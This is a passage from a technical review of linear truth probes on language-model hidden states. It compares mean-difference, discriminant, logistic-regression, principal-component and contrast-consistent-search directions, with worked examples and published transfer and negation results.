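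With real samples the two directions can be far apart. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicts between instructions rather than truth, compares all three labelled recipes on Llama-3.1-8B by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity, ignoring sign and averaged over layers, was 0.296 between the discriminant and logistic regression, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.022 between the mean difference and the discriminant. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average of 0.013 for two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. All three directions still separated the classes cleanly, so good classification doesn't show that two recipes have found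 the same vector.

The weights of a fitted probe are also easy to misread. In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant has a negative weight on the second dimension only to cancel noise. True statements don't have lower values there. Sadeghi and Becker's formula undoes this by multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes pooled around one average. If the example has equal numbers of true and false statements, that matrix has the rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which points along the mean difference again.

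### One setting between the discriminant and the mean difference

The choice between the discriminant and the mean difference isn't all or nothing. Sadeghi and Becker use a family of directions with a single setting λ:

*d* ∝ (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹δ

*I* is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance in every direction. At λ = 0, the formula gives the discriminant if *S* has an inverse. As λ grows, *S* matters less and the direction approaches that of δ.

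In the two-dimensional example, the formula reduces to (1 + λ, −0.9). Setting λ = 1 halves the correction and gives an AUROC of 0.87 on data with the original correlation, 0.74 if the correlation vanishes and 0.69 if it reverses. At λ = 10, the AUROCs are 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, close to those of the mean difference. A larger λ lowers accuracy on data like the training data but makes the probe less sensitive to changes in the correlations.

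The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the hidden states, which varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to one with the same total variance spread equally across all directions. Their probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best near that value in all three models.

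The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect. At the minimum of the cost *J*, the direction satisfies

*d* = (1/α*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ

If α is very large, *d* is close to zero and the probe gives every statement nearly the same probability, which is the share of true statements in the training data. When half the statements are true, this probability is ½ and the sum works out to δ/(4α), a short vector along the mean difference. If the researchers rescaled the dimensions, the result in the original coordinates is δ with each component divided by that dimension's variance. A comparison between logistic regression and the mean difference thus depends on the penalty, because a heavily penalised probe may differ little from the mean difference.

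### More dimensions than statements

The ideal conditions assumed unlimited data. The cities set has 1,496 statements, while a hidden state in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. The deviations of the 1,496 statements from their two class averages span at most 1,494 directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 2,602, the estimated variance is exactly zero, even though new statements would vary there.

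A covariance matrix with zero variance in some direction has no inverse, so the plain discriminant doesn't exist. As λ approaches 0, the direction given by the regularised formula approaches that of the part of δ at right angles to all the within-class deviations. Along that direction, all true training statements have one score and all false ones have another. This perfect separation results from having too few training statements, and the scores of new statements will scatter.

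The discriminant also amplifies sampling error along directions with a small but positive variance. Let *e* be the variance along one of the principal axes of *S*, and suppose that half of the *n* statements are true. The sampling error of the mean difference along that axis has variance 4*e*/*n*. The discriminant divides the mean difference along that axis by *e*, so the error variance becomes 4/(*ne*), which is largest where the statements vary least. Dividing by *e* + λ instead gives an error variance of 4*e*/(*n*(*e* + λ)²), which never exceeds 1/(*n*λ).

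The same shortage of data affects logistic regression. With more dimensions than statements, many vectors separate the training set without error. Without a penalty, making any of these vectors longer lowers the loss, so no finite solution exists. As Marks and Tegmark note, the direction then tends towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest points of both classes. This boundary depends on the few statements closest to it, and replacing them can turn it considerably. A penalty ensures a unique solution, but the formula for *d* in the previous subsection shows that this solution is always a weighted sum of the training states. A second sample of statements spans a different part of the space and so gives a different direction.

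The mean difference needs no inverse, and its errors shrink through ordinary averaging. Suppose two researchers each compute it from their own *n* statements, half of them true. The cosine similarity of their directions will be roughly

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 4*T*/*n*)

where *T* is the total within-class variance over all dimensions. If *T* is 25 times ‖δ‖², the similarity is about 0.50 with 100 statements each and 0.91 with 1,000.

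Lee and colleagues' results show that the estimated covariance helps a probe only with regularisation. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they separated factual from false answers with an average AUROC of 0.952 using penalised logistic regression. This fell to 0.790 when they first whitened the hidden states with the estimated covariance, because whitening magnifies low-variance directions that are mostly noise. A discriminant whose covariance estimate they had pulled towards a round shape, as λ also does, reached 0.920, compared with 0.834 for the plain mean difference.

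### A split-half test of stability

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of directions directly in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, though for sentiment rather than truth. For each of three languages (English, Hausa and Yoruba), they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each with one pleased and one annoyed message. They set aside ten topics for choosing the layer, then repeatedly split the other 15 into groups of seven and eight, computed a direction from each group, and took the cosine similarity of the two directions. They kept all pairs on a topic in the same group so that shared subject matter couldn't inflate the similarity.

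They did this for both mean differences and the weights of logistic regression probes, using the same 20 divisions and the same layer. For English messages in the smallest of their three Gemma 4 models, read at the final token, the average similarity was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. Mean differences agreed better in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method that they could compare, and in 17 of these the 95 percent interval for the difference in similarity excluded zero. Some combinations were unstable with both methods, such as Yoruba in the same model at the same token, where the similarities were 0.105 for mean differences and −0.016 for probe weights.

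The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference. Said and colleagues chose each layer to maximise the agreement between mean differences, and they fixed the penalty for logistic regression instead of tuning it. A stronger penalty would probably have made the probe weights more stable, since it moves them towards a mean difference. But the gaps are large, and theory predicts them for groups of only 28 or 32 pairs.

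A probe with unstable weights can still classify better than chance. In the Yoruba condition, a probe trained on the ten layer-selection topics classified 62.5 percent of the remaining messages correctly, with an interval entirely above chance. When many directions separate the classes about equally well, different training samples can produce different directions. A stable direction may also represent something other than the intended concept. In one Yoruba condition, directions from different topics had a similarity of 0.943 in an early layer, but the sentiment direction there had a similarity of 0.997 to a direction for sentence length. The researchers excluded such layers.

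There is less evidence that the method is stable for truth. Lee and colleagues split the questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, into two halves that shared no categories. The mean differences from the two halves had an average similarity of 0.849, so on that data they were about as stable as in the best sentiment conditions. But the similarity between mean differences from different data sets was only about 0.12. Lee and colleagues did not report the split-half check for probe weights.

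### The first principal component

The first principal component needs no labels. It is the unit vector *d* that maximises the variance of the scores, *d*ᵀ*Cd*, where *C* is the covariance of all the hidden states. If half the statements are true,

*C* = *S* + ¼δδᵀ

so the difference between the classes is only one contribution to the variance among many. The first principal component finds truth if that contribution dominates. In the two-dimensional example it doesn't. The first component is (1, 0.87), which follows the correlated noise, and its AUROC is 0.65, worse than either labelled recipe.

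Fixed templates and topics help because they reduce *S*. In Marks and Tegmark's curated sets, the first two components visibly separated true from false statements in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. In the smallest model, number comparisons instead clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The method also doesn't determine the sign, so someone has to decide which end of the component means "true".

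### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search is the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Write each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the hidden state of each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state.
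3. Convert both states into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, using the same *d* and *b* and the same formula as logistic regression.
4. Adjust *d* and *b* to minimise the average over all pairs of (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².
5. For a new question, compute ½(*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻) and answer "Yes" if it exceeds 0.5.

The first term in step 4 is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when one of them is 0. Three examples show why the method needs both:

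| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The optimiser could minimise the consistency loss alone by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, and the confidence loss alone by labelling every statement false.

One version of each question ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a direction that only detects the final word would satisfy both losses perfectly. Step 2 removes this constant difference by subtracting separate averages from the "Yes" and "No" versions. The truth signal remains because "Yes" is the correct answer to some questions and "No" to others. If "Yes" were always correct, step 2 would remove the truth signal as well.

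The subtraction doesn't remove every alternative to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) emphasises that more than one feature can satisfy the loss. For example, if each prompt mentions somebody's opinion, exactly one of the two answers agrees with it, so agreement with that opinion satisfies the loss as well as truth does.

Another problem is that the method can sort answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Reversing the signs of *d* and *b* turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*, and the total loss stays the same if the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and reported the better accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to use conjunctions to determine the sign without labels. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) also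 trains without labels but uses them to measure accuracy.

A principal component can replace the optimiser. After step 2, Burns and colleagues subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state in each pair, which cancels whatever the two versions share, and took the first principal component of the differences. Average accuracy was 70.1 percent, about one point below the full method, which suggests that most of the method's accuracy comes from the pairing and the subtraction of averages.

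### When to use each recipe

| Recipe | Sensible when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Statements are few, the test data will differ from the training data, or the aim is to change the model's answers | Ignores correlations that could sharpen the classification, and absorbs any property more common among true statements |
| Discriminant with λ | The test data resemble the training data and one wants a formula rather than an optimiser | Fails if the correlations change, or if λ is too small for the sample |
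| Logistic regression with a tuned penalty | Labels are plentiful and accuracy on similar data is all that matters | Weights vary between samples and are hard to interpret |
| First principal component | The statements vary in little besides truth, or one wants to explore the data before fitting anything | Finds whatever varies most |
| Contrast-consistent search | Labels are unavailable but opposite statements are easy to write | Finds another property that also differs between the two statements |

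Marks and Tegmark used the discriminant when they tested a probe on the held-out part of its own training set, and the plain mean difference when they tested it on any other set. This choice follows from the two-dimensional example, since the covariance correction helps only if the new statements vary in the same way as the training statements. Someone who doesn't know what the test data will look like can choose λ by validating on a topic left out of the training data. Validating on more statements from the training topics would tend to favour a λ that is too small.

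## Testing both methods on facts they have not seen

In theory, a fitted probe should classify better than the mean difference when the test statements vary in the same way as the training statements, and it may do worse when the two vary differently. Published comparisons on real hidden states range from no measurable difference to a gap of more than 0.3 in AUROC. Differences in how researchers set up the comparison probably explain much of that range.

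### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both methods should learn from the same statements, with hidden states from the same token and layer. The best layer may differ between the methods, so picking the one where logistic regression scores highest gives logistic regression an advantage over the mean difference. Researchers can instead fix the layer in advance, or let each method use its own layer, chosen on validation data. The mean difference has no settings, but logistic regression has a penalty, and a bad choice of penalty may be enough to make it score worse.

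AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here, because a threshold can fail on new data even when the probe still mostly ranks true statements above false ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested logistic regression probes on medical questions in four writing styles. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 in textbook prose, 0.97 in a patient's wording, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in colloquial wording, so no single threshold would suit all four.

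The comparison also needs an interval for the difference between the methods. Researchers can get one with a bootstrap:

1. Draw facts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many facts as the test set. Keep the true and false statements about a fact together.
2. Compute both methods' AUROC on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

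The two methods classify the same statements and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between their scores usually varies less than either score does. Their separate confidence intervals can therefore overlap even when one method is reliably better.

Finally, the test needs a baseline that uses only the words of each statement, not the model's hidden states. It measures how much of a probe's score is achievable without the language model.

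### What to hold out

"Unseen" can mean several things, and each kind of hold-out guards against a different shortcut.

| Held out | Example | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Other statements from the same list, possibly about the same cities | The probe memorised individual statements |
| Entities | Cities that appear in no training statement | It relied on features of particular cities |
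| Topics | Spanish words instead of cities | It relied on features of the topic |
| Wording | Negated or colloquial versions | It relied on features of the sentence form |
| Source | Questions from a different exam | It relied on how one set of authors wrote the false answers |

Holding out rows is the weakest test. In the cities set, every city has one true and one false statement. If researchers train on a random 80 percent of the rows, about 80 percent of the test statements will have their counterpart in the training set. The medical study measured the effect of such overlap. Between textbook prose and the other styles, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.053 when the test included new versions of the training facts, and by 0.095 on facts that were absent from training.

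The same study compares several ways of holding out test data. The researchers trained logistic regression on seven medical specialties and tested it on eight others, repeating this for five random splits of the specialties. Performance fell by 0.031 on average, about a third of the drop from a change of style. It fell more when the questions came from a different exam, by 0.12 for medical questions from MMLU (a general knowledge test) and 0.21 for MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams.

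A direction may score low on new material because the material is harder, rather than because the direction failed to transfer. AUROC varied from 0.710 for rheumatology to 0.859 for nephrology, although changing specialties lowered it only slightly on average. A probe trained on the new material itself gives a useful reference score, and Marks and Tegmark included one for each of their test sets.

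The MedMCQA result also shows why researchers should vary one thing at a time. The questions are much shorter than those in the training exam, but expanding them made almost no difference. When the researchers had a language model turn 100 of them into patient histories and left the answers alone, AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original exam. When the same model also rewrote the answers, as it had done for the training data, AUROC rose to 0.727. Either the original wrong answers were unusually deceptive, or the probe had partly learned to detect the language model's writing style.

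### The first transfer tests

Marks and Tegmark compared the mean difference, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained on statements about cities or on number comparisons, with and without the opposite statements, and tested on all their other true-false sets. To test on the same set they trained on, they held out a random 20 percent of its rows.

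The mean difference was less accurate on average than the other two methods in the smallest model, but about as accurate in the larger ones. A plausible reason for the gap is that surface features dominate the smallest model's hidden states, so a method without a covariance correction picks up more noise. However, the mean difference computed from cities and negated cities performed poorly in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

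The choice of training statements mattered for every method, and adding the opposite statements improved transfer. When the training statements were about cities, most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped, although neither resembles the other test sets. After training on both, all three methods classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models.

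Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and text probability are correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. The truth probes must therefore use more than probability.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they cover one family of models from 2023. The main comparison averages accuracy over very different test sets, so two methods with the same average could do well on different sets. The negated city statements and the conjunctions also reuse the cities from the training statements, so for a probe trained on cities they test new wording rather than new entities.

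### Changes of style in medical questions

The medical study tests new facts and new wording together. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in the four styles, which made 4,000 texts. The researchers asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether the answer in each text was medically correct, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They trained on 400 facts in textbook prose and kept the other 100 for testing.

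They computed the mean difference in the layer where logistic regression had done best on textbook prose, a choice that favours logistic regression. The table shows each method's AUROC averaged over the four models. In the three styles other than textbook prose, the test texts include new versions of the training facts.

| Style | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Mean difference minus logistic regression |
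|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | −0.022 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | −0.014 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | +0.058 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 | −0.009 |
| All four | 0.721 | 0.724 | +0.003 |

The overall difference between the methods was only 0.003 because their advantages in different styles largely cancelled out. Logistic regression was slightly better in three styles, while the mean difference was clearly better on clinical notes, which consist of fragments and abbreviations. On these notes, the mean difference did better in all four models, and its average advantage on held-out facts alone was 0.070.

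The fitted weights in logistic regression probably depend on correlations among the textbook hidden states that don't hold for clinical notes. The researchers instead blame the L2 penalty for tying the probe too closely to textbook prose. This is doubtful, because a heavier penalty moves logistic regression towards the mean difference. The penalty was fixed rather than tuned, and a stronger one might have closed part of the gap.

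The choice of token changed the size of these differences. At the first token of the answer, logistic regression was ahead by 0.072 on textbook prose but behind by 0.118 on clinical notes and 0.054 on colloquial wording. Logistic regression's average loss outside textbook prose also varied from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on the rule for choosing the layer, a range wider than most of the differences between the two methods.

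### Fifty questions and a choice of answers

A fitted probe is unlikely to learn the covariance from only a few labelled examples, so the mean difference should be competitive. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correctness Is a Direction* on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They scaled all hidden states to length 1. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average state of the wrong answers from the state of the correct one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. For a new question, they scored every candidate answer along this direction and picked the highest.

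They also trained logistic regression on the same 200 hidden states, four for each question. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the mean direction's for every model and task. On ARC-Challenge, the mean direction's accuracy ranged from 44.7 percent in the weakest model to 80.0 percent in the best.

The data support a weaker claim than Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the mean direction captures everything that can be learned from 50 questions. In their test, only differences above about 8 points are statistically significant, so it could have missed a real advantage of 3 or 4 points for either method. They also chose the layer using the mean direction, which may have favored that method. And 200 examples are too few to estimate the covariance well in a space of at least 1,536 dimensions, so the result may not hold for logistic regression with thousands of labels.

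The task format also helps the mean difference. All candidate answers follow the same question, so anything the question adds equally to their scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. It can still affect how answers to different questions rank, which is what AUROC usually measures.

This effect seems substantial in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The mean direction picked the right ARC-Challenge answer 61.1 percent of the time, but its AUROC over answers to all questions was only 0.693. If the four scores for a question varied independently and followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to only about 46 percent correct choices. Variation shared by the answers to one question could explain the difference. A covariance correction can reduce this shared variation, but doing so adds little to a probe's score on a test based on picking answers.

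### Class means inside a small subspace

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, make the stronger claim that two class averages are enough to detect correct answers. They studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and kept all answers to a question on the same side of each split. But they first reduced the full hidden state to between 2 and 8 dimensions using partial least squares (PLS), and then classified each answer by the nearer class average.

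PLS chooses directions one at a time. Each is the direction whose scores have the highest covariance with the labels, after subtracting what the earlier directions account for. The first is the mean difference in the coordinates PLS uses. Later directions also depend on how the hidden states vary, so they bring in part of the covariance correction.

The earlier two-dimensional example makes this concrete. The class averages differ by (1, 0), both dimensions have variance 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.9. Assume equal numbers of true and false statements:

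1. The first PLS direction is (1, 0), which gives the score *x*₁.
2. The pooled variance of *x*₁ is 1.25 and its covariance with *x*₂ is 0.9, so the part of *x*₂ that *x*₁ predicts is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72 times *x*₁.
3. The remainder *x*₂ − 0.72*x*₁ is lower for true statements, so the second score is 0.72*x*₁ − *x*₂.
4. The class averages differ by 1 on the first score and by 0.72 on the second. In the original space, the line between them corresponds to the direction (1, 0) + 0.72 × (0.72, −1) = (1.52, −0.72).

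The direction computed from class averages in a PLS subspace has an AUROC of 0.88, which is between the plain mean difference (0.76) and the discriminant (0.95).

Cho and colleagues' results are consistent with this reading. The mean difference in the full hidden state had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the model, and PLS added between 0.034 and 0.081. Within the PLS subspace, nearest neighbours, a kernel method and several other more elaborate classifiers all came within 0.02 of a linear probe in nine models. Keeping too many dimensions hurt performance. In GPT-2, a probe scored 0.758 with three PLS dimensions and 0.621 with 32.

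The subspace may also lose some of the signal. Logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.80 in GPT-2 and 0.84 in GPT-2-Large, while the best subspace probes reached 0.758 and 0.791.

Cho and colleagues attribute their result to correct and incorrect answers differing in their average but not in their covariance. But the covariance can still matter when both classes share it. If the classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, the Fisher discriminant is the best possible classifier, and the mean difference is equally good only if it points in the same direction as the discriminant.

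Cho and colleagues also compared the methods with different numbers of labels. In Qwen2-7B, class averages and logistic regression were within half a percentage point of each other with up to 100 labels. With 400, class averages scored 0.907 and logistic regression 0.894. Cho and colleagues reason that an average takes fewer examples to estimate than a separating plane, but the advantage should then be largest with the fewest labels. Their logistic regression used a fixed penalty, which may have suited small samples better.

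### A large advantage for the discriminant

Sadeghi and Becker got a very different result with the regularised discriminant. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on true and false answers from TruthfulQA and on positive and negative reviews from Yelp. On held-out questions and reviews, the best discriminant had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The discriminant was therefore ahead by at least 0.07 in all six combinations of model and concept.

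The discriminant's score is slightly inflated because it is the best over a grid of regularisation settings, but picking the best of a few similar settings could hardly produce a gap this large. Lee and colleagues also found that the mean difference scored well below both the regularised discriminant and penalised logistic regression.

Several differences in design could reconcile these results with the near-ties:

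| Comparison | Labels for training | Reduction or rescaling | Test | Position of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical study | 800 texts | none for the mean difference | ranking across questions | mostly in the upper half |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 200 answers | states scaled to length 1 | choice within a question | 56 to 70 percent of depth |
| Cho and colleagues | four fifths of the answers in each fold | dimensions standardised, then 2 to 8 kept | ranking across questions | 46 to 75 percent in models above 1 billion parameters |
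| Sadeghi and Becker | an estimation subset of the answers or reviews | none | ranking across questions or reviews | about 44 percent |

Dimension reduction explains much of the conflict with Cho and colleagues. Their mean difference in the full hidden state scored 0.72 to 0.91, which largely overlaps Sadeghi and Becker's range of 0.60 to 0.89. Both studies found that the raw mean difference leaves useful information unused, and they differ mainly in what they compare it with.

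The quality of the fitted probe also matters, because a probe that could be tuned better makes the mean difference look sufficient. Both teams tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues' logistic regression, which used a fixed penalty, scored 0.92, lower than any of Sadeghi and Becker's best discriminants. The answer lists and layers differed, but part of the gap may come from tuning.

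The effect of the layer is harder to judge. The layer Sadeghi and Becker used was nearly optimal for the discriminant but may not suit the mean difference, which might improve in a later layer where truth accounts for more of the variation.

The prompt may matter for the same reason. In the medical study, the researchers asked each model to judge the answer, so the last token of the prompt should carry a fairly strong signal about the verdict. Sadeghi and Becker recorded the end of a plain question and answer, or of a review, where other features may add more noise. Only three of their six combinations concern truth, and the rest concern sentiment.

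None of these published comparisons varies these factors one at a time. On present evidence, a well-tuned discriminant or logistic regression ranks answers better than the mean difference when the answers are like those in the training data and there are enough labels. The mean difference does nearly as well when labels are few or when the task is to choose among answers to the same question. It was clearly better only on the clinical notes, the most unfamiliar style.

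### Wording-only floors

A high AUROC for either method could come partly from the text itself. If false statements tend to contain different words from true ones, hidden states will reflect those words, and any reasonable classifier will find them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score one can get from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the words. The ceiling is the best score one can get from the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom. The probe's share of the headroom is

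*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.96 out of a possible 1. If a classifier that sees only the words scores 0.50, the probe closes 92 percent of the gap between that score and 1. If the classifier scores 0.90, the probe closes only 60 percent of the gap.

Garg estimated such floors for four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth, and their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely accounted for others. In one test of transfer to negated statements, the wording-only floor for truth was 0.50, the level of guessing, while published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Those probes covered 92 and 98 percent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score of 1, so the wording doesn't explain their success on that test.

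Careful construction of the data makes a low floor more likely. The cities set, for example, balances both cities and countries between true and false statements, so a classifier that treats the words separately gets little information from them. But the floor also depends on the simple inputs used. A classifier given data on which cities and countries often occur together could do much better than one that only counts words. A floor of 0.50 therefore rules out simple cues in the wording, but not every property that correlates with truth.

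Other studies report narrower baselines that use only length. In Cho and colleagues' data, a probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54. The medical researchers also tested their probe on 84 questions patients had posted on Reddit, with correct and incorrect answers of nearly equal length. A classifier that used only the word count scored 0.51. The probe scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.542 on the smallest model. These checks rule out length as a shortcut, but not vocabulary or phrasing. The rewritten MedMCQA answers especially need a fuller check, because AUROC rose sharply once the same language model had written both the training and the test answers.

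### Reading a small gap

Suppose logistic regression classifies 62 percent of 500 statements correctly and the mean difference 60 percent. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 2 ± 6 points for the gap. But they aren't independent, because both methods classified the same statements. If the methods disagreed on 50 statements, and logistic regression was right on 30 of those and the mean difference on 20, accounting for the overlap narrows the interval to about 2 ± 2.8 points. This interval includes both zero and an advantage of 4 points, so the result doesn't show whether logistic regression is better or the methods are equally good. Researchers can claim that two methods are practically equal if they decide in advance how large a difference would matter and the whole interval lies within that margin.

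A gap in AUROC also matters more when the scores are close to 1. An increase from 0.70 to 0.72 reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 30 to 28 percent. An increase from 0.97 to 0.99 reduces it from 3 to 1 percent, which removes two thirds of the errors. A high floor makes a gap matter more too. If the words alone give 0.90, a gap of 0.02 is a fifth of the possible improvement.

If the gap between the two methods is smaller than the effect of choosing another reasonable layer, token or penalty, it is weak evidence for either method. It also helps to compare them separately on each kind of test material. In the medical results, the overall gap was only 0.003, but the mean difference scored 0.058 higher on clinical notes. Someone who expects the wording to change should give the score on unfamiliar wording more weight than the average.

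## When one direction does not cover every kind of true statement

Inserting the word "not" into a statement can make a truth probe fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The model was LLaMA-30B, according to a summary of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that goes together with truth in those statements but not beyond them. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy on negated statements at roughly 20 percent.

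The early-layer city probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked negated statements almost exactly in reverse, with false ones above true ones. A probe that had lost the signal would have ranked them at random, so these probes still detected it, but with the sign flipped.

### A second direction that flips with "not"

Bürger and colleagues explain the reversal with two directions. The general direction *g* points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction *f* points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Their model of a hidden state is

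*h* ≈ μ + τ*g* + τ*p f*

where μ is the average hidden state of the statements on the same topic with the same polarity. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | τ | *p* | τ*p* | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | *g* + *f* |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −*g* − *f* |
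| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 | *g* − *f* |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −*g* + *f* |

The product τ*p* is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the word "not", so *f* may just represent whether the city and the country belong together.

The true and false averages are 2*g* + 2*f* apart for affirmative statements and 2*g* − 2*f* apart for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements picks up both *g* and *f*, but *f* has the opposite sign in negated statements, where it pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

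Bürger and colleagues estimate *g* and *f* by least squares, which means choosing the two vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the actual hidden states and the ones the formula predicts. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, the solution is simple. With δₐ and δₙ for the mean differences among affirmative and negated statements,

*g* = ¼(δₐ + δₙ) and *f* = ¼(δₐ − δₙ)

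The ordinary mean difference over the whole balanced set is ½(δₐ + δₙ), or 2*g*, so balancing the training data for polarity is enough to find the general direction without a new estimator.

### A worked example

Suppose the two directions are at right angles, the gap between true and false statements is 1 along the general direction and 2 along the polarity-sensitive one, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. In these two coordinates, the full gap is (1, 2) for affirmative statements and (1, −2) for negated ones.

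Training on affirmative statements alone gives the direction *d* = (1, 2). With unit noise, the AUROC is Φ(*d* · δ / √(2*d* · *d*)), where δ is the gap for the statements being tested. The AUROC is Φ(5/√10) = 0.94 for affirmative statements and Φ(−3/√10) = 0.17 for negated ones.

| Direction | AUROC on affirmative | AUROC on negated |
|---|---|---|
| From affirmative statements, (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.17 |
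| From negated statements, (1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| From a balanced set, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| (1, 2) or (1, −2), depending on polarity | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Balanced training removes the reversal but also discards the larger of the two signals. Someone who knows whether a statement contains "not" can switch directions and get an AUROC of 0.94 on both kinds of statement, so the second direction adds 0.18 here.

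In the example, *d* · δ for the affirmative direction on negated statements is 1² − 2², the squared general gap minus the squared polarity-sensitive gap. The order therefore reverses whenever the polarity-sensitive gap is larger. If the gaps were equal, the AUROC would be 0.5.

Real hidden states often have a stronger signal. Tripling both gaps raises the AUROC of the balanced direction to 0.98. The affirmative direction then scores almost 1 on affirmative statements but 0.002 on negated ones, which means it ranks false negated statements above true ones almost every time. Even so, adding the second direction to a probe trained on balanced data can raise its AUROC by at most 0.02.

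### How well the two-direction account fits

The measurements in LLaMA3-8B resemble the stronger version of the example. When Bürger and colleagues plotted affirmative and negated statements from all topics together, the general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. They also fitted both directions on all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

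To test whether two directions are enough, they subtracted each set's overall average activation, averaged the activations for its true and false statements separately, and computed the principal components of these averages. For affirmative and negated statements together, the first two components explained more than 60 percent of the variance. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to *g*, and the second had one of 0.97 to *f*. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations produced no prominent third component.

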